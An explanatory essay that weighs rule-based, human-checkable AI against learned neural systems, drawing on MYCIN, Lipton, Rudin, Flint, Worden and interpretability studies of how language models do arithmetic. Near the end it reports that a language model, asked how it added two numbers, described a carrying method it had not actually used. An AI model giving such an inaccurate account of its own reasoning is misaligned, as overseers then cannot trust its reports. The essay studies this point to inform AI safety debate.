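# The case for rule-based, human-checkable general AI over learned systems

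## Written rules, learned weights and the argument between them

Programmers can get a computer to make judgements in two ways. They can write the rules down, as a tax office does when it turns a tax code into software. Or they can give a program adjustable numbers and let a training procedure tune them on examples until the answers come out right. Nearly everything now called artificial intelligence (AI) is made the second way. A minority of researchers think this is a mistake for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. They think an AGI should run on explicit rules that somebody can read and check, so that its users could trust it roughly as they trust a calculator.

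In this debate, a rule-based system is a program whose behaviour follows from explicit rules written by people or by another program. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit data or increase reward.

### One task, done twice

Suppose a town has to decide each evening whether to send out a lorry to grit the roads. A rule-based system for the job might contain three rules:

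- Rule 1: if it is night and the sky is clear, the road is losing heat.
- Rule 2: if the road is losing heat and the air is below 3 °C, the road surface will drop below freezing.
- Rule 3: if the road surface will drop below freezing and the road is wet, send the lorry.

A small program called an inference engine starts with tonight's facts: it is night, the sky is clear, the air is at 2 °C and the road is wet. It looks for a rule whose conditions are all among the facts, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats this until no rule can add anything new. At first only Rule 1 applies. Its conclusion allows Rule 2 to apply, and Rule 2's conclusion allows Rule 3 to apply, so the lorry goes out. The engine also keeps a trace, a record of which rules it applied and in what order: Rule 1 from "night" and "clear", Rule 2 from "losing heat" and "2 °C", and Rule 3 from "below freezing"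 and "wet". An engineer who thinks 3 °C is the wrong threshold for a bridge can find the threshold in Rule 2 and change it.

The learned version has four inputs (night, clear, cold, wet), each 1 if true and 0 if false. The program multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds up the four products, and sends the lorry if the total is above 0.5. The weights start at arbitrary values, say 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a total of 0.6 for tonight. The training record shows that the road needed grit, so the total should have been 1. A common measure of the error is the square of the difference, here (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

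Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to each of its numbers in the direction that reduces the network's error. For the weight on "wet", the slope of the error is 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 1 = −0.8, so the error falls as the weight rises. The method subtracts a small fraction of that slope, say a tenth, which makes the new weight 0.2 − 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.28. The other three inputs were also 1, so their weights rise by 0.08 too.

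Tonight's total is now 0.92, much closer to 1. But a cold, clear, dry night now scores 0.64, so the lorry would grit a dry road. A second training example, a dry night with a target of 0, corrects this.

| | Night | Clear | Cold | Wet | Total, wet night | Total, dry night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| After the wet night | 0.180 | 0.280 | 0.180 | 0.280 | 0.920 | 0.640 |
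| After the dry night | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.280 | 0.536 | 0.256 |

Trying all sixteen combinations of inputs confirms that, with the final weights, the program reaches the same verdict as the three rules. But none of the four weights refers to heat or ice, and the only recorded reason the lorry went out is that 0.536 is more than 0.5. A clear sky counts about three times as much as cold air only because the two weights started at different values.

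With only four weights, a person can still see that "wet" matters most. This isn't possible in a deep neural network, which stacks many layers of such units and feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that each number in a simple linear model ties one factor directly to the outcome, while each parameter of a deep network connects in complex ways with the inputs and with other parameters. Nobody can tell what billions of weights do by reading them, or test the network on every input.

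### From Leibniz to the alignment forums

The wish to make reasoning checkable is older than computers. In *The True Method*, a short text probably from 1677, Leibniz asked why mathematicians settle their disagreements and philosophers do not. His answer was that mathematics contains its own test, which is done on symbols rather than on the things they stand for. For example, one can check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 by casting out nines, without counting any objects. Adding up the digits of each factor until a single digit remains gives 3 and 5. Their product is 15, which reduces to 6, and the digits of 612,105 also reduce to 6. Leibniz reasoned that if every thought had a symbol as exact as a numeral, two people who disagreed could take up pen and ink, and one would say to the other, "Let us calculate, sir."

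He added the condition that calculation can settle only what follows from the information given, and that this information must always come from some experience. For example, nobody can find out whether the road is wet by checking the three gritting rules. Later enthusiasts have sometimes dropped this condition.

The letters and fragments that the French logician Louis Couturat gathered in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012) show that Leibniz wanted reasoning to leave "visible traces on paper" that people could examine at leisure, which is close to what programmers now mean by a trace. He expected this to make logical fallacies as plain as slips in arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he drafted several versions of a universal calculus but published none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Influence on 19th Century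 Logic* treats it as an open question whether his calculi influenced modern logic or only anticipated it.

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which held a specialist's knowledge of a narrow subject as if-then rules. The best-known is MYCIN, which gave advice on bacterial infections. Programmers usually got the rules by interviewing the specialist. This was slow, and lecture slides from the University of Rochester still list it as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The largest attempt to get past it was Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, described Cyc as following on directly from Aristotle and Leibniz.

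Neural networks already existed in this period, and people already complained that they were opaque. Scientific American describes how Dean Pomerleau's network was steering a Humvee well until it came to a bridge and swerved. He grabbed the wheel in time, then had to devote part of his thesis to finding out what had gone wrong inside the network. For a long time this opacity mattered little to the field, because the front-runner was symbolic AI, the older tradition of formal rules and logic. In the early 2010s, neural networks vastly outpaced it, as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) recounts. In a 2019 essay, "The bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that build in human insight by hand have repeatedly lost to methods that rely on search, learning and a great deal of computing power.

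As learned systems were overtaking rule-based ones, the rule-based approach gained new supporters among people worried about the safety of general AI. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, described what it took to be a common view that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones but less widely used, and that safety may therefore justify investing disproportionately in the transparent kind. The post quoted Margaret Boden, who had called as early as 1977 for "intelligible and explicit" programs so that humans would keep control. It also quoted Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions, can be learned from data and still be open to inspection. These writers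 therefore object to neural networks and similarly tangled products of training, rather than to learning itself.

### The argument in five premises

No single author sets out the whole case. Put together from people who each hold a part of it, the case runs as follows:

1. People can check explicit rules.
2. Rules that have passed such a check earn the kind of trust we give calculators.
3. Learned judgements carry biases that nobody can read off from the system.
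4. Written rules can cover enough of the world for general intelligence.
5. A reasoner that people can check is a safer one.

Galliers (1988), quoted by MIRI, clearly stated the premise about checking: a theory written as logical axioms is "open to examination", so people can find out whether its parts contradict one another or behave in ways its makers did not expect. The nearest thing to a modern source for the premise about trust is Lenat and Marcus (2023). Their paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, holds that even a long chain of machine deductions can be trustworthy, because the full line of reasoning is always available and an auditor can trace each step to the source of the knowledge behind it. Leibniz thought a formal deduction would be as hard to dispute as a sum. Comparing an entire AI system to a pocket calculator goes further than Leibniz or Lenat and Marcus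 did, and is a reconstruction.

The premise about hidden bias, a systematic error or unfair dependence that reading the system will not uncover, also needs another step. In a 1999 passage quoted by MIRI, Rodvold observed that inspecting a network's weights and connections gives developers little explicit information about why it produced a given result. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, worry that the inscrutability of large networks hinders reliable evaluation. Both points concern missing reasons, and the claim that the judgements are also biased needs separate evidence.

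Johannes Mayer comes closest to asserting the fourth premise outright. In *Where are the people building AGI in the non-dumb way?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he compares AGI with QuickSort, a textbook procedure for sorting lists whose properties a programmer can see by looking at the code. He grants that an AGI would be far more complex, but he is "pretty sure" that someone could write one with the same readable structure, built of components and sub-components small enough to understand one at a time. He had talked to between 20 and 40 people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and nothing like this idea had come up. One reader raised the problem of coverage, the share of situations for which the rules give a sound answer. The reader argued that understanding the world involves knowing an enormous number of things like "tires are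 usually black", and that someone or something has to put them all in.

On safety, the post *MIRI's Approach* argues that creating a powerful AI system without understanding why it works is dangerous, and many people outside the rule-based camp would agree. But the premise in the list is the converse, that understanding a system is enough to make it safe. That doesn't follow, because a person can fully understand a machine that does harm.

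Someone who accepts every premise except the claim about coverage still has good grounds for using rule-based systems wherever a modest number of rules will do. The first and fourth premises are in tension, because wider coverage seems to require more rules, and more rules are harder to check. MIRI raised this problem in 2013, arguing that 200 logical rules may well be more transparent than a 200-node probabilistic network, but that it is far from obvious that 100,000 rules would be more transparent than 100,000 nodes. A defender of the whole argument has to show that a set of rules large enough for general intelligence could stay orderly enough for people to check, and much of the later dispute is about whether that is possible.

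### With learning or without it

In the strong version of the argument, people design all the algorithms and write in all the knowledge, with no gradient descent or other learning. Mayer's proposal is close to this. Designers would use only algorithms they can interpret from the start, instead of training weights that perform well and then trying to interpret them.

The weak version lets a learned system help write the rules, as long as the final program is readable. Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *Constructability*, propose that large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots, write an AI in plain code that a programmer can read. The models would submit each change for separate review before it entered the program, and only the audited program would be used. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, similarly casts language models as "meta-programmers" that design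 deterministic procedures, which then control critical systems under human oversight.

If models write the rules, broad coverage becomes more plausible, because a machine can write far more rules than a team of interviewers could collect. Checking becomes harder, because people must judge a large body of rules written by a model they have reason to distrust. There is also disagreement about what counts as readable. Galliers favored logical axioms over ordinary computer code, in which she thought an agent's properties are often implicit in the system as a whole and nobody can isolate the effect of one part. Segerie and Gédéon trust ordinary code, provided that its writers keep it modular.

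Lenat and Marcus hold neither version, although no advocates of explicit rules are better known. They concede that an inference engine runs much too slowly if its logic is rich enough to express anything one can say in English. They say Cyc has ways around this, but still conclude that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine the formal approach with language models. The learned part of such a system is still running when the system gives its answers.

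### Where the field stands in 2026

The leading general AI systems are all learned. Rules are still used, mostly in hybrids that researchers call neurosymbolic, and the established successes are in narrow tasks. Scientific American gives several examples. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a network with symbolic methods to solve Olympiad problems. Other projects have a language model translate a question into Python, run the code, and turn the result back into prose.

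AI researchers' opinions favor rules more than the record of the past fifteen years does. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most of them thought that a large amount of symbolic AI would be needed. The poll measured expectations, and the members endorsed combining symbolic AI with neural networks, so it offers little support for systems with no learning at all. Sutton told a reporter that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

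In the robotics researcher Jiayuan Mao's hybrid system, a neural network picks out the objects in a scene, and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her figures, which Scientific American reprints from Nature, a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. The hybrid needs a tenth as many, and with a hundredth it still reaches 92%. A person can follow every step of the symbolic program. But if the network mistakes a green cube for a blue one, the program will apply its rules correctly to a false fact, and the record of its steps will list the cube as blue without revealing the error.

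## What makes a design checkable by a person

In Mao's hybrid, a person can read every line of the symbolic program and still not find out that the system has confused a blue cube with a green one. A defender of rule-based AI therefore needs more than a readable system. A system is inspectable if people can examine, one by one, the parts that determine its behaviour. It is human-checkable if it is also small enough, or well enough organised, for a person to establish whether it is right. A published neural network is inspectable, since anyone can look up its ten-millionth weight, but nobody can tell from that weight whether the network is right.

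An explanation supplied afterwards doesn't make a system checkable either. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which is added to a model that may remain opaque. In one of his examples, one model chooses actions and a second describes the strategy in words. The second learned from human players' explanations, so its account can sound plausible and still misdescribe how the first model chooses. Lipton points out that people also misdescribe their reasons, and that colleges have attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination.

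Simplicity is closer to what makes a design checkable, but simple things can still be hard to understand. Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* notes that a ring in abstract algebra has a very short definition but takes training to understand, while most people easily follow complicated social situations. A 3D printer is hard to understand just by looking at it, but a good manual makes it manageable. So a small system can still be hard to check, and good organisation can make a large one checkable.

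### Reading, tracing and asking for the source

An engineer can check the three gritting rules in several ways. She can read the rules to learn what the program will do on any night, including future ones. She can read the trace for one night to check that the decision to send the lorry followed from the facts. She can also ask where each rule came from. The 3 °C in Rule 2 might be based on years of measurements from the town's own roads, or on a guess.

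These checks catch different faults. If the threshold is wrong, the trace will still look correct, because the program applied the threshold as written. If freezing fog can ice over a dry road but no rule covers fog, neither traces nor sources will reveal the gap. The engineer can only notice it by reading the whole rule set and thinking about what it leaves out.

The effort needed to check a single decision also grows more slowly than the effort needed to check the whole system. Lipton observes that a decision tree can become enormous while the path through it for any single case stays short. For example, a tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,048,576 end points. Anyone can follow one case through its 20 questions in a few minutes, but reading the entire tree would take years. People who call such a system transparent often have the short path in mind, but trusting it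 in advance requires checking the whole tree.

### The case for building it readable

Mayer's QuickSort comparison illustrates full checkability. QuickSort sorts a list by picking one number, called the pivot, moving smaller numbers to its left and larger numbers to its right, then doing the same to each side until no piece has more than one number. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, 9 and the pivot 5, it puts 2, 1 on the left and 8, 9 on the right, then sorts those two pieces.

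A reader can convince herself with a few observations that this works for every list. If both sides end up sorted, the whole list is sorted, because everything on the left belongs before the pivot and everything on the right belongs after it. Each side is shorter than the list it came from, so the process must end, and a piece with one number is already sorted. Mayer hopes people will be able to check a general AI in the same way, and thinks this would automatically provide everything that researchers now try to achieve by interpreting trained networks.

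Flint imagines an engineer who trains a neural network to sort integers and finds that it passes every test. The tests cover only lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, so the engineer has no assurance beyond those limits, which matters if one wrong answer could kill people. Because the training did not follow a design, Flint would have to work one out afterward. He would go through the network layer by layer, writing fragments of ordinary code for what each piece seems to do, until they formed a sorting method that a person could check.

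However, a reader can check QuickSort more easily than a general intelligence, because "sorted" has an exact definition and nobody has an equally exact definition of good judgement. *MIRI's Approach* conceded in 2015 that nobody knew how to write a program even for the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible, given a computer the size of Jupiter. Mayer is confident that a readable AGI exists, and the analogy gives some idea of what reading one would be like, but neither is evidence that people can find it.

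### Design and search

*Search versus design* argues that some artifacts are readable because engineers build them up from parts they understand, and shape each part so that a simple and accurate story about it exists. A programmer can use a database knowing that one command adds a row to a table and another retrieves it, without knowing where the bits sit in memory. Flint calls a part together with its story an abstraction layer. A story counts as accurate if people can treat the part as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised.

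He then defines a comprehensible artifact recursively, as an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, held together by only a limited amount of "glue". A car qualifies because a driver can learn the pedals, a mechanic can open the engine, and the engine's parts have manuals of their own. A network that tells cats from dogs is easy to describe as a whole, since it takes in a picture and puts out a label, but nobody knows how to break it into well-defined parts that are also easy to describe. It is therefore an abstraction layer but not a comprehensible artifact. The distinction is useful because people often mistake a clear description of what a system does for an understanding of how it works.

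In search, by contrast, engineers specify a score and use a procedure such as gradient descent to try candidates until one scores well. Flint argues that search produces unreadable results by default, because most programs that would do a given job are convoluted and the procedure does not select for readability.

*MIRI's Approach* illustrates the danger with an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, a search that varies candidate designs and keeps the better ones, to find a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. Engineers regard capacitors as essential for this, but one evolved circuit used none of the available capacitors. Its tracks acted as a radio antenna that picked up a signal from a nearby computer, and the circuit amplified that signal. The circuit passed its test but would have failed in a room without the computer. Testing it in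 a simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed the problem in advance.

This is good evidence that passing tests is not enough, but weaker evidence that reading the design is enough. An engineer reading the circuit diagram would have noticed the missing capacitors and become suspicious, which would have been very useful. But a reader can only check a design against the surroundings she has in mind. The diagram doesn't show the computer across the room, so she would have had to think of radio herself.

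Flint's contrast is also less sharp in practice than in the definitions. He grants that people write tangled code when they keep adding to a program without reorganising it, so design doesn't guarantee readability, and search sometimes produces readable parts. He describes *Zoom In* (2020), in which Chris Olah and colleagues found parts of a network trained on images that assemble a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and others that carry out simple logic such as AND and OR. Flint found this exciting but stressed that years of work had recovered only fragments, from networks with a much simpler job than a general AI would have.

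He himself states the more serious difficulty for the rule-based side. When he wrote, people could train a program to tell cats from dogs but did not know how to design one. He therefore proposed automating design, so that more computing power would produce artifacts that were more readable as well as more capable.

### Readable models found by search

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University has argued that for many decisions people don't have to choose between a learned model and one they can read. In her 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models...*, she argues that engineers should train a readable model from the start instead of building an opaque one and adding an explanation afterwards. As Flint recounts her work, one kind of readable model is the rule list, a short series of conditions that the program tries in order. An example predicts that a man aged 18 to 20 will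 be arrested within two years. If that condition fails, it predicts the same for someone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three, and otherwise it predicts no arrest. A learning algorithm found the rules, but a defence lawyer can read them in a minute and object that the first one depends on sex.

Rudin expects such models to be accurate because every dataset is finite. A finite dataset can't determine precisely which model is best, so there are usually many models that perform almost equally well. If that group is large, it probably includes a readable one. On this view, the main difficulty with readability is finding that model, because searching for the best short rule list is a harder mathematical problem than running gradient descent. Researchers do that work once, when they develop the algorithm.

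The argument is persuasive for a table with columns such as age and number of offences, where a reader already understands the inputs. It is weaker for images. For these, Rudin suggests a network that classifies a bird by matching regions of the picture with regions of known bird pictures. A person can check whether the matches are sensible, but can't see how the network's early layers determine what counts as a match.

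Lipton doubts that whole classes of model can be called interpretable. His strictest notion of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person could take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Long rule lists and deep trees fail that test, and a compact neural network might pass it more easily. A looser notion is decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. Linear models seem to have this, but the meanings can be fragile. For example, the weight that ties vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton also cites his own work on clinical records, in which simple linear models performed nearly as well as neural networks only after people had engineered the inputs so heavily that the inputs were hard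 to interpret.

Even so, one of his examples shows why reading is worth the effort. Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. The pattern was real, so a test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. A doctor who read the statement "asthma lowers the risk" would see at once that nobody should use it to decide who gets treated first.

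*Beyond the Black Box* (Hu, 2025) applies the readable approach to general intelligence. It proposes "Weight-Calculatism", an architecture that stores knowledge as a graph of concepts called logical atoms. In one operation, pointing, an active atom activates the atoms linked to it. For example, "smoke" activates "fire" and "toxic". Another operation, comparison, determines whether two things are the same or different. To choose an action, the program multiplies benefit by probability, and every benefit traces back to a list of initial weights for basic values such as survival and knowledge.

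Hu, a student at Tongji University, has tried the design on two scenarios he invented. In one, a hungry scholar in a burning building can carry out either scientific notes or canned food. The program scored the notes 20.80 and the food 0.80, and printed its reasons. In the other, a crew meets unknown life-forms, and the program chose to monitor them from a distance. Hu reports no comparison with any other system and writes that the work "remains at a conceptual stage". A reader can trace the 20.80 back to the weight on the survival of civilisation, but this doesn't show whether that weight is right. The plan for scaling up would also make the design somewhat less readable. Engineers would refine 100 to 500 atoms by hand, language models would help fill in the rest, and each atom would carry an embedding, a list of numbers used to measure similarity in meaning.

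### Long arguments and their sources

Lenat and Marcus base their case on traces and provenance, and don't require anyone to read the whole system. Explanation is the first of sixteen abilities they say a trustworthy general AI should have. A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should get increasingly basic knowledge until the answers reach first principles or given facts. They admit that this is a higher standard than people usually hold each other to.

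Lenat and Marcus's claim that long arguments can be trusted holds for strict deduction, where true premises and valid steps make the thousandth conclusion as true as the first. But they also say that most of what anyone knows is true only by default. Even the rule that every person has an older biological mother must have exceptions, or there would have been infinitely many people. If a chain has 100 default steps that each hold 99% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain holds only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366).

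A trace doesn't improve that figure, but it shows an auditor which 100 steps to check. At a minute per step, she would finish in under two hours. This is an advantage over a system that shows no steps, although she will have checked only one answer.

### MYCIN, a system people did read

MYCIN, the adviser on bacterial infections, is a good test because its builders designed it so that people could question it, and later wrote candidly about the results. Under a typical rule, number 009, if a bacterium is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The strength of the evidence is 0.8, a number the team called a certainty factor. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reports that the rule writers wrote every rule using a library of about 60 building blocks, so the program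 could translate any rule into English.

The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule behind the program's current question, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. In the finished program, a doctor could type WHY or HOW at any point.

Scott and colleagues reproduce a session in which MYCIN displayed a question about whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program displayed its current goal, which was to determine the organism's category. It had already established that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection had not come from the hospital, Rule 037 would conclude with strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae.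 A second WHY brought up the next goal, identifying the organism. When the doctor used HOW to check the basis for the oxygen finding, the program cited Rule 027. For the Gram stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question he had answered.

MYCIN's advice was also good. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, had a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods choose ten difficult cases of meningitis. For each case they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one author was a computer. They judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings (65%). The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, ranging from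 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student got 30%. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, while two of the five faculty members each failed to do so once.

The result is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them, because the best faculty member was only two ratings behind and the test covered only ten cases of one disease. It also fits oddly into the argument for readable systems, because the evaluators saw MYCIN's prescriptions but not its rules or traces. They could have tested a neural network the same way.

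### What Clancey found missing

William Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. Although the rules came from experts, they often didn't make sense to learners. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but neither fact appears in the rule or anywhere else in the program.

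A person who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If an infection is likely to kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, the drug is worth giving even though it will blacken the child's teeth, but someone who has only the rule can't work this out. MYCIN answered WHY with the rule and goal that had prompted its question, so a doctor could follow the chain of goals to the top without learning why any rule was true.

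Other things were missing too:

- The order of conditions within a rule mattered. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and then that the patient be an alcoholic. The first condition is there so that the program won't ask about a child's drinking, but it looks exactly like a medical finding.
- The order of the rules decided which question came first, and that order was just the order in which people had typed them in.
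- The certainty factors mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how dangerous it would be to overlook it, so a reader who took 0.8 for a probability would be wrong.

Readers could see every condition and number in the rules, but only the authors had the knowledge needed to judge them, and sometimes even they lacked it. Many physicians couldn't readily say why the rules they followed were correct. Clancey and a colleague eventually reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, but needed many hours with the original authors to unravel them.

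Provenance, as Lenat and Marcus use the term, would have helped, since a note attached to the tetracycline rule could have recorded the problem with teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in the 1970s the team thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He later came to see it as an after-the-fact account of why somebody wrote the rule, which helps later readers interpret and improve the rule but doesn't prove it right.

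### How much one person can read

A person who reads one rule a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 60 × 8 × 250 = 120,000 rules in a year. At that rate, the 100,000 rules in MIRI's comparison would take ten months. Ten million rules would take 83 years, and Cyc's collection runs to millions. One minute per rule is also optimistic, since Clancey wrote an essay a few months after joining the MYCIN project on why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand.

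If rules were independent, 83 readers could check all ten million in a year. But faults also arise from combinations of rules that look fine separately. For example, a rule to grit every road below freezing and a rule to keep salt off a certain bridge are both sensible, but they conflict on that bridge on a cold night. A set of 120,000 rules contains about 7.2 billion pairs, which would take one reader 60,000 years to check at a minute a pair. Checking for faults that involve three rules would take far longer.

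Modular design is the standard way to reduce this work, and it helps enormously. Suppose engineers divide the same rules into 1,200 modules of 100 rules each, and modules affect one another only through short, accurate descriptions. The reader now has 5.94 million pairs of rules to check within modules (4,950 in each), plus 719,400 pairs of modules. That would take one person about 55 years, or a team of 56 about a year. Flint's limit on glue has the same purpose, which is to keep the amount anyone must hold in mind at once roughly constant as the system grows.

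These savings depend on the descriptions being true. Someone has to check that too, and MYCIN's history suggests that such a check could miss problems. The term "significant" in its rules gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, because each author only needed it to produce the right advice. The program still performed well, but a reader who checked one group of rules under the first meaning and another under the second would have approved both without noticing that the word meant different things in each. Software can search for contradictions much faster than people, and a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof, can rule out some faults completely. Neither would have flagged "significant", because no rule contradicted another.

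## The comparison with calculators

Someone who adds two eight-digit numbers on a pocket calculator may well be the first person ever to add that pair. She can still rely on the answer because engineers can show that the calculator's method works for every pair. Supporters of rule-based AI hope to justify trust in a reasoning machine in the same way. In their view, the only basis for trusting a neural network is its record so far.

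Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute in California makes the comparison in his essay *AI and World Models* (2026). He argues that people can trust a pocket calculator or a spreadsheet only because they have a "tractable theory" of it, a description simple enough that someone can use it to prove the device works for any pair of integers. Testing then confirms that the device fits the description.

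Worden, however, would keep the neural network in a general AI and surround it with a safety system that can veto its outputs. He wants the safety system's model of the world to use symbolic AI or ordinary software. Extending the comparison to a whole general AI requires combining his account of calculators with Mayer's hope for an AGI as readable as QuickSort.

### Two hundred cases and a proof

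To add 36 and 59 on paper, a child adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. Each column contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different columns. A person could check all of them in an hour.

An argument by induction extends those 200 checks to numbers of any length. The claim is that after any number of columns, the digits written so far, plus the carry, equal the sum of the parts already added. This is true before the first column, because both sides are zero. Suppose it is true after *k* columns, and the next column has digits *a* and *b* and an incoming carry *c*, each worth 10^*k* times its face value. One of the 200 checks confirms that *a* + *b* + *c* = *w* + 10*c*′, where *w* is the digit to write and *c*′ is the new carry. Writing *w* in this column and passing *c*′ to the next, where it counts ten times as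 much, therefore keeps the two sides equal. The new carry is never more than 1, since the largest possible sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so one of the 200 checks also covers the next column. The claim therefore holds after every column, and the method is right for all numbers.

Real calculators work in binary. Normcore Tech's *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (2024) describes how a calculator converts key presses into binary digits, holds them in memory registers, and does all its calculations by variations on addition. In binary addition, each column has only eight possible cases to check. An engineer must also confirm that the machine takes the columns in order and sends each carry to the right place, but the part that does this is a small circuit or a few lines of code.

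Suppose a tester has a sealed device and doesn't know how it works. She tries a million random pairs of numbers of up to eight digits, and every answer is right. If the device were wrong on a fraction *p* of all pairs, the chance of a million right answers would be (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in a million, so she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower than that. But there are 10^16 possible pairs, so her test can't rule out roughly 30 billion wrong answers, and it doesn't show which pairs would produce them.

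She could try every pair in about four months at a billion sums a second. Numbers of up to 20 digits form 10^40 pairs, which would take the same machine about 3 × 10^23 years. The induction covers those numbers too, without any extra work.

### Worden's case against networks

Worden gives the example of a program that multiplies by looking up each answer in an enormous table. Nobody knows where the table's entries came from. The program passes 120 tests, but the table is the only theory anyone has of how it works, so nobody can prove anything general about it, and its next answer may be wrong.

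He thinks a neural network is in the same position. A full account of one would list billions of connection weights, and the only way to use the list to predict the network's output for an input would be to run the network on that input. More training can raise average scores, but in his view it only makes the account longer.

This argument rests on a general view of engineering, in which engineers test a device mainly to confirm a theory about it, then rely on the theory for cases they haven't tried. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it almost never leaves its rails, so nobody assessing its safety has to consider how it would run on other surfaces. A simpler theory needs fewer tests. Worden argues that a theory with billions of arbitrary numbers starts out so improbable that no finite amount of testing is guaranteed to make it credible.

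Test results can support predictions about untested cases, so Worden goes too far when he writes that a network which passes a test has passed only that test. The tester with the sealed device had no theory, but she could still conclude that fewer than about 3 in a million pairs were wrong. That conclusion is good enough for some purposes, but it holds only if future inputs arrive in the same way as the test inputs did. It fails if the work changes or if somebody looks for inputs that break the device. A general AI would have to cope with both, so Worden's worry is sound for the systems that concern him most.

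He also claims that a tractable theory of a large network is impossible even in principle. Addition is a good test of this claim because researchers have closely studied how language models do it.

### How language models add

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, added 36 and 59, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

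When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But it had used the same internal processes as before, which did not include carrying. According to the researchers, the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text. A rule-based system's trace can't differ from its calculation in this way, as long as the program writes the trace while applying the rules.

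The component for "6 plus 9" was also active outside arithmetic exercises, when the model filled in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed to 1998. So they had found a part that does the adding and could predict the effect of replacing it.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports something similar in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model stores a number as positions on several circles, each recording the remainder after division by a different number. For example, 17 is at position 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10, and 17 on the circle for 100. To add two numbers, the model adds their positions on each circle separately. It uses the same mechanism for dates. To find the month six months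 after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

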